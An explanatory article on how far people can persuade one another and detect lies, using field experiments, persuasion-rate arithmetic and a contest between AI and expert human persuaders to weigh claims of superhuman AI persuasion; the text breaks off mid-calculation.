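# The limits of human persuasion and lie detection, and what they imply for claims of superhuman manipulation

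## What persuasion and lie-detection studies measure

Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or action by communicating with them. For about a century, researchers have used field experiments to measure how much people can persuade one another. In 1924, for example, the political scientist Harold Gosnell compared Chicago voters who got a card reminding them to register with voters who got none. Other researchers have tested how well people can tell lies from honest statements.

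These human limits now also serve as a benchmark for AI. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Judging that prediction requires knowing the human level and what would count as exceeding it.

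### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A person who tells a friend that a good band is playing at the pub, and so gets them to come along, has persuaded them by giving a reason they could check and weigh. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses a definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which requires that the attempt succeed, that the speaker intend it, and that the listener have some freedom to refuse. Many empirical researchers use the word more loosely. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, applies it to both the informative and the non-informative parts of a message, so an honest argument and a misleading advertisement both count.

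Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who cannot afford a trip to the pub but goes because a friend makes them feel guilty, by implying that only a bad friend would say no. Muir and colleagues add that the person might equally see this as harmless persuasion, or as coercion if they felt they had no choice.

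Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Most people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though it hides nothing and tricks nobody. Ordinary intuitions also do not match the theories very well. When Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK to rate 42 techniques of influence, participants saw persuasive techniques as covert but mostly harmless, and manipulative and coercive ones as overt but harmful. The researchers had expected persuasive techniques to look open and manipulative ones hidden. Friendliness and humour can conceal a purpose that a threat makes plain, so asking people whether they felt manipulated will probably miss some important cases.

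On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without lying, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. A speaker can also lie without deceiving anyone, since a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

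Lying therefore depends on what the speaker believes. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade to mislead the guards, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true, so checking the facts would not have exposed the lie. Detecting lies is thus a different skill from detecting errors.

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener's *Coercion* uses the standard example of a robber who says "Your money or your life". The victim fully understands the situation and hands over the wallet because the robber has made the alternative unbearable. Anyone with a weapon can do this without persuasive skill, so we learn little from coercion about the power of words.

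Experiments on attitudes usually measure how much people's attitudes change, but not whether the persuader used good reasons, bad reasons presented as good ones, or both. Because a large effect could come from any of these, superhuman persuasion, if it exists, would not necessarily be superhuman manipulation.

### What "superhuman" could mean

Altman's prediction can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another:

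1. AI persuades better than typical experts, such as professional canvassers, who talk to strangers on behalf of a campaign or a charity.
2. AI persuades better than the best human.
3. AI persuades well enough to control almost anyone.

OpenAI's safety rules once included a version of the last claim. Its "Preparedness Framework" (OpenAI, 2023), published that December, was designed to track catastrophic risks from its models. The framework's "Critical" threshold for persuasion was content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" contrary to their natural interest, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. An online essay, *Levels of superpersuasion*, also sorts the possibilities by degree, and contrasts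 choosing a Ford over a Toyota with devoting one's life to a cause at an AI's urging.

An AI could be more persuasive than any human and still be very far from controlling people. Suppose the best human persuader shifts listeners by 5 points on a 100-point scale. An AI that shifts them by 10 would be twice as persuasive, but most people would still hold roughly the views they started with. Working out whether anything could shift people much further takes argument as well as measurement.

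"The best human" can mean the most persuasive person anyone has tested, or the most persuasive that any human could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest so far between AI and skilled people. Across its first two experiments, the most persuasive individual, a championship debater who had received coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. That 9.9 is the highest among 275 people arguing by text with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already trusts. There is also a higher limit, the most that any possible persuader could achieve. It depends as much on the listeners as on the persuader, and contests between existing persuaders cannot measure it.

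### Measuring an effect

To measure persuasion, experimenters randomly assign people to receive a persuasive attempt or not, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. They take the difference in outcomes between the groups as the persuasive effect. Counting how many people agree with a speaker afterwards is a poor measure, because many of them agreed beforehand or came because they were sympathetic.

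The comparison group's activity also affects what a study measures. A group that does nothing is a weak comparison for a group that has had a conversation, since answering the same question twice, or chatting pleasantly for a quarter of an hour, may itself shift people's answers. An active control removes that problem by giving the comparison group a similar experience without the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100. Their software then randomly assigned each participant, as they arrived, to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the stance again. Before any coaching, debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, which is the effect of the persuasion beyond that of simply talking to a chatbot.

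Researchers usually report such results in percentage points, whose meaning depends on the outcome measured. On a 100-point rating scale, an effect of 8.3 points is the average change in rating, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have shifted by about 8 points, or one person in twelve may have swung from total opposition to total support while the rest stayed put. When the outcome is a yes-or-no act such as voting, percentage points are a share of people, so a 2-point rise in turnout means 20 extra voters in every thousand. Rating scales also limit the change a study can record, since a listener who starts at 95 can rise by only 5.

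Studies that use different scales are hard to compare in points, so many researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift moves the average listener from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. The drawback is that the same shift looks larger among people who mostly agree with one another. Their standard deviation might be only 10 points, which would make a 5-point shift 0.5 standard deviations.

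### The persuasion rate

Campaigns in the field raise another difficulty. Many people never see the message, and some of those who do see it were going to act anyway. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of people reached, and not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

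where

- f is the persuasion rate, in per cent;
- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do the thing in question, such as vote;
- eT and eC are the shares of each group whom the message reached;
- y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all.

The formula can be derived by assuming that a share y0 of each group would act without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, the message reaches a share e and persuades a fraction f of those it reaches, so the total share who act is y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Writing this out for both groups, subtracting one from the other and solving for f gives the formula, except for the factor of 100 that converts the fraction to a percentage. Researchers can rarely observe y0, so they usually substitute yC, which is safe when few people in the control group got the message or when its effect was small.

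In a field experiment in New Haven before the 1998 congressional election, canvassers went door to door urging people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% in the group they set out to visit and 44.8% in the control group, a difference of 2.4 points. But the canvassers reached only 27.9% of their list. Dividing 0.024 by 0.279 gives 0.086, the effect per person reached. Dividing that by 0.552, the share who would not have voted without a visit, gives 0.156, a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Gosnell's postcards raised registration in Chicago by far more, from 33% to 42%, but their persuasion rate is slightly lower, at 13.4%, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow count everyone on the list as reached.

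Those two divisions can also make a small effect look large. In a hypothetical case from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, but only a tenth of the group receives them and 80% would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%. They caution that the rate varies with the message, the sender and what the audience already believes. The statistical paper *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate. A persuasion rate is best read next to the raw difference, and should never be compared with a percentage-point effect from another study, because the units differ.

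### Skill and luck

Claims about the best persuaders or the best lie detectors depend on ranking individuals, and every ranking reflects both ability and chance. Suppose 100 people each toss a fair coin 100 times and try for heads. Nobody has any skill at this, but their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 5, and the winner will typically have around 62 heads. If the winner then tosses the coin another 100 times, the expected score is 50.

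The same thing happens when people differ in earnest. An observed score is true ability plus luck, and if the luck is unrelated to the ability, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

observed variance = true variance + luck variance

Suppose several persuaders each try to win over 100 listeners and succeed about half the time, and their scores have a standard deviation of 6. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5. Subtracting the variance due to luck (25) from the observed variance (36) leaves 11, whose square root is about 3.3. This is the between-person spread, the standard deviation of true skill, and it is little more than half the observed figure. Luck accounts for more of the observed spread when each persuader meets fewer listeners.

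Hackenburg and colleagues faced this problem, since their debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment. The record of 9.9 points is already adjusted for luck by pulling each person's raw result towards their group's average. They also checked the raw results. Of 318 estimates, some of them for the same debater before and after coaching, 3 were significantly higher than the AI's at the conventional 5% level. If all 318 had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would be expected to pass that test by chance, so these 3 are no evidence that anyone in the sample was really better.

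### Scoring a lie-detection test

In a typical lie-detection test, a judge watches or reads a series of statements, some honest and some not, and labels each one a truth or a lie. The judge's score is the percentage of statements labeled correctly.

When half the statements are lies, a judge with no ability scores 50% on average, however they guess. Tossing a coin gets half of the lies and half of the truths right on average, while calling everything true gets all of the truths and none of the lies right. If a share p of the statements are lies and a guesser says "lie" at random a share q of the time, the expected score is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q), which equals one half for every q when p is one half. With any other mixture, 50% is no longer the right benchmark. If only one statement in ten is a lie, calling everything true scores 90% but detects no lies. How accuracy figures translate to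 ordinary life therefore depends heavily on how common lies are and how readily people believe what they are told.

Luck also affects lie-detection scores. On a test of 20 statements, half of them lies, a judge who tosses a coin for every answer has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a thousand such judges take the test, about 20 will score 75% or better.

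## How far messages move people, and how much the choice of message matters

Election campaigns offer some of the best evidence on how much ordinary persuasion achieves, because they spend heavily on it and sometimes let researchers choose at random which voters to contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 such field experiments from the United States and added nine new studies. In general elections, where candidates carry party labels, contact in the last two months shifted the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people. The contact included mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is −0.29 to 0.55 points.

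That average rests mainly on mail, and judging by the widths of the individual confidence intervals, one large mail experiment that found an effect of 0.01 points supplies about 70% of the statistical weight. Evidence on face-to-face conversation was much thinner, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In their experiments in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the estimated effect of canvassing was about −0.25 points, with an interval from roughly −2.2 to 1.7. The visits may have shifted support by a point in either direction, but they almost certainly did not raise it by five. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation for the small effect, since the same organisation had raised support for its candidate in a Philadelphia primary by about 11 points the year before.

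Campaigns did better where the ballot carried no party label. They shifted votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The estimate for primaries is higher, at 4.5 points, but its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so it is less certain than Kalla and Broockman imply when they call the effects clear. They argue that a party label settles the choice for most voters, and that by the last weeks of a general election people have already learned from the news whatever else they care to know.

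Advertisements also have small effects in surveys, where researchers can make sure that people watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans, in 59 experiments spread over eight months. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it praised or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even with a sample of that size.

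Coppock and colleagues found similar effects for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in contested and safe states, and for attacks and positive messages. They saw little sign that such small averages hide large effects on some people and opposite effects on others, as many researchers had suspected.

The measured effects are sometimes much larger for outcomes other than candidate choice. The table gives some of the persuasion rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated, with the raw figures behind them.

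| Persuasive attempt | Outcome | With the attempt | Without it | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to three postcards urging people to vote | Turnout | 42.8% | 42.2% | 1.0% |
| Phone calls from a youth voting campaign | Turnout | 71.1% | 66.0% | 20.4% |
| Fox News on local cable | Republican vote share | 56.4% | 56.0% | 11.6% |
| Newspaper endorsement of Al Gore that readers would expect | Support for Gore | 75.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% |
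| Newspaper endorsement of Gore that readers would not expect | Support for Gore | 55.1% | 52.0% | 6.5% |
| Extra clothing catalogues sent to infrequent customers | Bought something | 36.7% | 33.9% | 4.2% |
| Charity letter | Gave money | 12.2% | 0% (assumed) | 12.2% |
| Charity letter with a gift of four postcards | Gave money | 20.6% | 0% (assumed) | 20.6% |

Several of the highest rates are for voting and giving to charity, which most people already approve of. A phone call can get a willing voter to the polls without changing any opinions. The Fox News figure, by contrast, concerns which party people support, and it reflects up to four years of access to a channel rather than one message. It is also sensitive to error, because only about 3.7% more people watched the channel in towns that had it. The calculation therefore turns a difference of 0.4 points into a rate of 11.6%, and would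 magnify any error in that difference in the same proportion.

Commercial advertising has a mixed record too. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe tests by the brewer Anheuser-Busch in which sales rose both where the company increased advertising and where it cut advertising. In an online experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements spent 3% more than the control group, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

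### How quickly effects fade

Early in a campaign, messages often persuade people, but the effect doesn't last. In the experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected, a television campaign raised support for its candidate by 5.4 points when researchers measured immediately, but the estimate was −0.2 points when they measured later. A mail campaign's estimated effect fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. Closer to election day, similar tactics usually had no effect even when measured immediately.

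Canvassers' effects can fade in the same way. Working America raised support for its candidate in a 2015 special election in Washington state by 6 points, but in a survey after the election the effect was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the Philadelphia primary, the estimate fell only from 11 points to 9 over several weeks, though the second figure is imprecise. This difference fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that a message can make voters focus on one consideration, but the advantage disappears once they also think of party loyalty and the other side's arguments. In a primary, party labels don't distinguish the candidates, so party loyalty can't reverse the effect.

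Because the effects of messages fade, experiments that ask people their opinion a minute after a message ends measure the peak effect. A campaign that wants the effect on election day has to deliver the message late, when competition is strongest, or keep repeating it.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a conversation, usually about ten minutes long, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with a voter. An early study of the technique, published in *Science* in 2014, reported that short conversations had a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. The journal retracted it months later, after its first author admitted falsifying details. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Broockman and Kalla exposed the problems when they tried to repeat the study, then published their own experiment suggesting that the technique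 did work.

In that experiment, 56 canvassers in South Florida talked with voters about transgender people or, in the comparison group, about recycling. The 501 voters who came to the door had already joined what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys, so they had little reason to give answers that would please the canvassers. Those who talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale, and the change was still present three months later. Attack advertisements briefly lowered support for a law against discrimination in both groups, but the difference between the groups remained.

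Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, set out the technique in a form that others could test. In their version on unauthorised immigrants, the conversation went as follows:

1. The canvasser asked for the voter's view on a policy and what they saw as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were one, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion when they really needed it.
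3. The canvasser showed interest in the answers, did not criticise hostile remarks, and asked questions that let the voter say aloud what the stories implied.
4. The canvasser corrected common misconceptions, explained their own support for the policy, and asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why.

The reasoning is that people resist arguments partly to protect their self-image, since giving way means admitting a mistake and may feel like being manipulated. A claim such as "immigrants are a small share of the population" also invites a rebuttal, while a personal story is hard to rebut.

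To test whether the stories mattered, Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned voters to the full conversation, to a shorter one with the same arguments but no exchange of stories, or to a brief chat on another subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 people. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average, and the effect on policy views was still there about four and a half months later. People who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies on average, compared with 29% in the comparison group.

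The full conversation also took longer, 11 minutes compared with 5, so extra attention might explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman think this unlikely, because a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one in their second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people. In that experiment, canvassers who only showed a video of other people's stories did as well as those who also exchanged their own. Conversations by phone had about half the effect.

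Deep canvassing stands out more for how long its effects last than for their size. On comparable measures, the South Florida experiment found an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, and the three later experiments found 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. First results are often the largest, partly because striking findings attract attention and follow-up studies. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly.

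Deep canvassing does not always work, and its effects do not always last. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, a field experiment published in 2025, found that a week after the conversations, they had increased support for sending fewer people to jail, but the gains held up poorly after a counter-message and after six months. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that Broockman and Kalla found no effect in their one experiment on abortion.

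### Why published effects run too high

Journals prefer striking results to null ones, and researchers often do not write up experiments that found no effect. When Kalla and Broockman asked colleagues for studies of campaign contact, they heard of at least five experiments with null effects that nobody had written up. The average published effect is therefore larger than the true one, and the gap is wider when studies are small.

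Suppose a message's true effect is to move people by 2 points, and many teams test it in experiments whose estimates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A result is statistically significant at the usual level only if it exceeds about 5.9 points, which happens in about one experiment in ten. If journals publish only significant positive results, the average published effect will be about 7.3 points, more than three times the true one, even if every experiment is honest and competent. With samples large enough to cut the standard deviation to half a point, nearly all the experiments would be significant and the published average would be about right.

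Coppock and colleagues note that if only their significant effects on candidate ratings had been published, readers would have seen one large positive result from October, a large negative one from May and two other negative ones. Theorists might have tried to explain what was special about those advertisements or those weeks. The full set of 59 experiments shows mostly small effects that vary by chance.

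The best measure of the bias comes from research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. Not every nudge is a persuasive message, but research on both faces the same pressures. For their 2022 paper *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted, such as signing up for a programme, by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves, so academic nudges may really be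 somewhat stronger.

A dispute in the same year shows how much an estimated effect can depend on the correction for publication bias. Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudging and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but noted signs of moderate publication bias. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results are missing. Their corrected average was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from 0 to 0.14, and they concluded that no evidence for nudging remained.

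Some nudges may work even if that conclusion is right. Statistical corrections rely on guesses about unpublished results, and an average over very different interventions can be near zero even when some of them succeed. DellaVigna and Linos didn't have to guess, because they had the results of all the government trials, and the average effect was small but clearly positive. Complete records like these deserve more trust than a raw or corrected average of published studies.

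Famous messages may be especially likely to prove less persuasive than first reported, since researchers tend to cite impressive results. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier work on three highly cited ways of presenting climate change and found limited evidence that they persuade. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies in a single preregistered study of 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically significant effects.

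### How much a better message buys

Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, describes the research as fragmented, with few findings that generalise. Books on persuasion are nonetheless full of advice on finding an unusually good message, which a persuader might still hope to do if the average message does little.

In their 2021 paper *Message design choices don't make much difference to persuasiveness and can't be counted on*, Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken examined 30 common choices, such as whether a health leaflet should stress what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting, and whether an advocate should mention the other side's arguments. Across 1,149 studies, the better and worse options typically differed by a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The option that was better on average was often worse in a given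 case. For most of the choices, the range within which a new study's result would probably fall included results favoring either option.

Some messages persuade more than others, but general rules may not predict which ones. Coppock and colleagues estimated that presidential advertisements changed vote choice by 0.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between advertisements, although their statistical test could not rule out that all the advertisements were equally effective. American campaigns ran a larger set of tests in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements in 146 experiments with more than 500,000 respondents. An analysis of all these tests, including the failures, found small but meaningful differences between advertisements. Popular theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited help in predicting which would do best, and how well the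 theories predicted varied from one election to another.

Professional experience does not seem to help much in predicting which political messages will persuade people. For their 2024 paper, *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked political professionals and ordinary people to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, and compared the predictions with the results of large survey experiments. Both groups did barely better than chance. Ordinary people greatly overestimated the effects of messages in general. After the researchers allowed for that, the professionals were not meaningfully better at telling strong messages from weak ones.

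The way to find a good message is therefore to make several and test them. A rough calculation shows what this could be worth. Suppose a campaign makes ten advertisements whose true effects have an average of 0.7 points and a standard deviation of 2, as in Coppock and colleagues' estimates. The best of ten typically lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so its effect would be about 3.8 points. In practice the campaign has to pick the winner of a test, and luck also affects who wins. If luck adds as much variance to the test scores as the real differences do, the expected effect of the winner is

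0.7 + 1.54 × 2 × √0.5 ≈ 2.9 points.

A campaign that picked an advertisement by guesswork would get 0.7 points. If the real differences are as large as the estimate, testing could make the chosen advertisement four times as effective, but the change would still be about 3 points. Making more versions brings diminishing returns. With a hundred advertisements instead of ten, and tests of the same quality, the winner's expected effect rises only to about 4.3 points. Anyone who can write and test messages cheaply, with or without AI, gains this advantage, but the variation in the messages' effects limits its size.

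### Fitting the message to the person

Messages might also work better if they were tailored to each person. The best-known evidence is a 2017 paper by Sandra Matz and colleagues, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They used Facebook "likes" to find audiences who were extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and showed them advertisements written for one personality or the other. Across three campaigns that reached 3.5 million people, advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones.

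Those percentages describe changes in very rare events. The campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Increasing purchases by half is commercially useful, but almost everyone who sees the advertisements still buys nothing.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson also questioned in 2018 whether the comparison was fair, because Facebook did not assign the advertisements at random. Its software is designed to show each advertisement to the users most likely to respond, so two versions aimed at the same audience can reach different people within it. Some of the apparent benefit of matching may come from that difference, and we therefore cannot tell from the experiment how much the psychology contributed.

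Ben Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem by running survey experiments in which they controlled who saw which message. For their 2023 paper, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, they tested messages on policy issues in advance and used machine learning to choose the best one for each kind of person. When all the messages promoted the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives they tested. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and matching messages to several characteristics worked no better than matching them to one. In a second study, where they used the software to choose which policy each person saw a message about, the advantage was smaller.

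Generative AI removes a practical obstacle, because it can write a new message for every reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used the language model GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views on immigration, in one experiment with 1,862 Americans, and on the politics of school teaching, in another with 1,819. They compared four approaches with control conditions:

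- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's characteristics and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

The messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes.

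Like the chatbot in that last result, deep canvassing relies on patient, non-judgmental questions. One difference is that canvassers also tell stories, while the chatbot offered no information or stories of its own and worked only with what people told it. Kalla told The Assembly that the canvasser's personal story matters most. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) also reports evidence that hearing about another person's experience helps. Good listening may make people more willing to hear something new, but it doesn't give them new information or stories to consider.

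Argyle and colleagues caution that they tested tailoring to a particular set of traits, in a single session of a few minutes at most. Rarer information about a person, or a relationship built up over time, might do more. AI also had much larger effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with debaters, so six short turns with GPT-4 don't show the limit of what a chatbot can do. But the findings are evidence against the idea that personal data alone would give a persuader great power. Matching the messenger to the listener also seems to add little. Across six canvassing experiments, researchers found no detectable benefit when the canvasser and the voter shared a race, age group or gender.

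Targeting can also help by finding the people who are open to persuasion at all. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see which kinds of voters responded, and then sent its canvassers to those voters. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Kalla and Broockman add that the method finds persuadable voters only in some elections, and that few campaigns can afford it.

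### When a small effect is enough

Persuasion can have a small effect and still decide a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Al Gore would have won if 269 Bush voters, about one in 22,000 Florida voters, had switched to him. Coppock made the same point about advertising in Yale University's summary of the research, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020).

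In most elections, the margin is wide enough that the size of the effect matters a great deal. In an electorate of one million, a candidate who trails by one percentage point is 10,000 votes behind. Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so about 5,000 have to switch. At Kalla and Broockman's average for general elections, one vote per 800 people contacted, the campaign would have to contact four million people, four times the electorate. If an advertisement made each viewer 0.7 points more likely to support the candidate, the campaign would need about 714,000 viewers. At 3.2 points, the average for ballot measures, it would need to reach about 156,000 people.

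These figures assume that the effects last until election day and that the other side does not respond. Rival campaigns usually advertise too, and may win back as many voters as they lose. A small advantage most helps a campaign that can reach many more people than its opponent, or can afford to test many more messages before choosing one.

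## How much people differ in persuasive skill

A more skilled persuader might make a larger difference, even if a better message adds only a few points. Stories about great orators, star salespeople and con artists suggest that a few people are far more persuasive than everyone else. Testing this requires giving many persuaders the same task, similar listeners and enough attempts to separate skill from luck.

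### A contest among human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and skilled people also lets us compare the human persuaders with one another. Each conversation was about one of ten policy stances and typically had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI.

To find talented amateurs, the researchers first held a tournament. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people from the UK, recruited online, held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 listeners. The persuaders estimated to be most effective advanced from each round. The researchers invited about the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 of them competed.

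The table shows how far each group moved listeners on the 100-point scale, compared with the neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Four days' notice, and about three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
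| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the 56 | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy stances that everyone argued for. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the groups except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

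The best group was about twice as persuasive as ordinary people with no preparation. Differences among the skilled groups are much less certain, because their intervals overlap. Despite their long professional experience, the canvassers did not outperform amateurs who had done well in a three-week tournament, although the canvassers were used to talking rather than typing. They also had only a modest effect in fundraising, their own field. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave listeners a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6.

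Coaching may not have made debaters more persuasive. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see both how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made about 54% more checkable factual claims. But in the direct comparison of debaters before and after coaching, the gain was only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

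Style also mattered little. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the human persuaders' average effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

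### Estimating the spread between individuals

Group averages could hide a few brilliant individuals. To look for them, Hackenburg and colleagues used a random-effects model, which treats each persuader's true effect as a draw from a bell curve centred on the group's average. The width of that curve is the between-person spread, τ. The variances of skill and luck add up as before, but luck matters less the more conversations each persuader has. If σ is the standard deviation of luck in one conversation, and each persuader has n conversations, then

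observed variance of persuaders' averages = τ² + σ²/n

The model estimates σ from how much each person's results vary from one conversation to the next. It then finds the value of τ that best explains the remaining differences between people.

Pooled across the groups, the estimated spread was about 0.7 points. For the elite debaters alone it was zero, meaning their results varied no more than luck would predict. The researchers still used the pooled 0.7 for them, because they did not take the zero as proof that all 56 were equally good.

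With a mean of 8.3 and a spread of 0.7, we can estimate how good an exceptional debater would be. On a bell curve, one person in a thousand lies at least 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so a one-in-a-thousand debater would move listeners by

8.3 + 3.09 × 0.7 ≈ 10.5 points.

Even one in a million would reach only about 11.6.

The model also explains why the best individual estimate in the whole contest was only 9.9, barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7. Judging by the width of the study's confidence intervals, the results of single conversations vary by something like 20 points. Each coached debater had about 25 conversations, so luck would shift a debater's average by about 20/√25 = 4 points. To predict someone's true effect, the model multiplies their lead over the group by

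τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) = 0.49/(0.49 + 16) ≈ 0.03.

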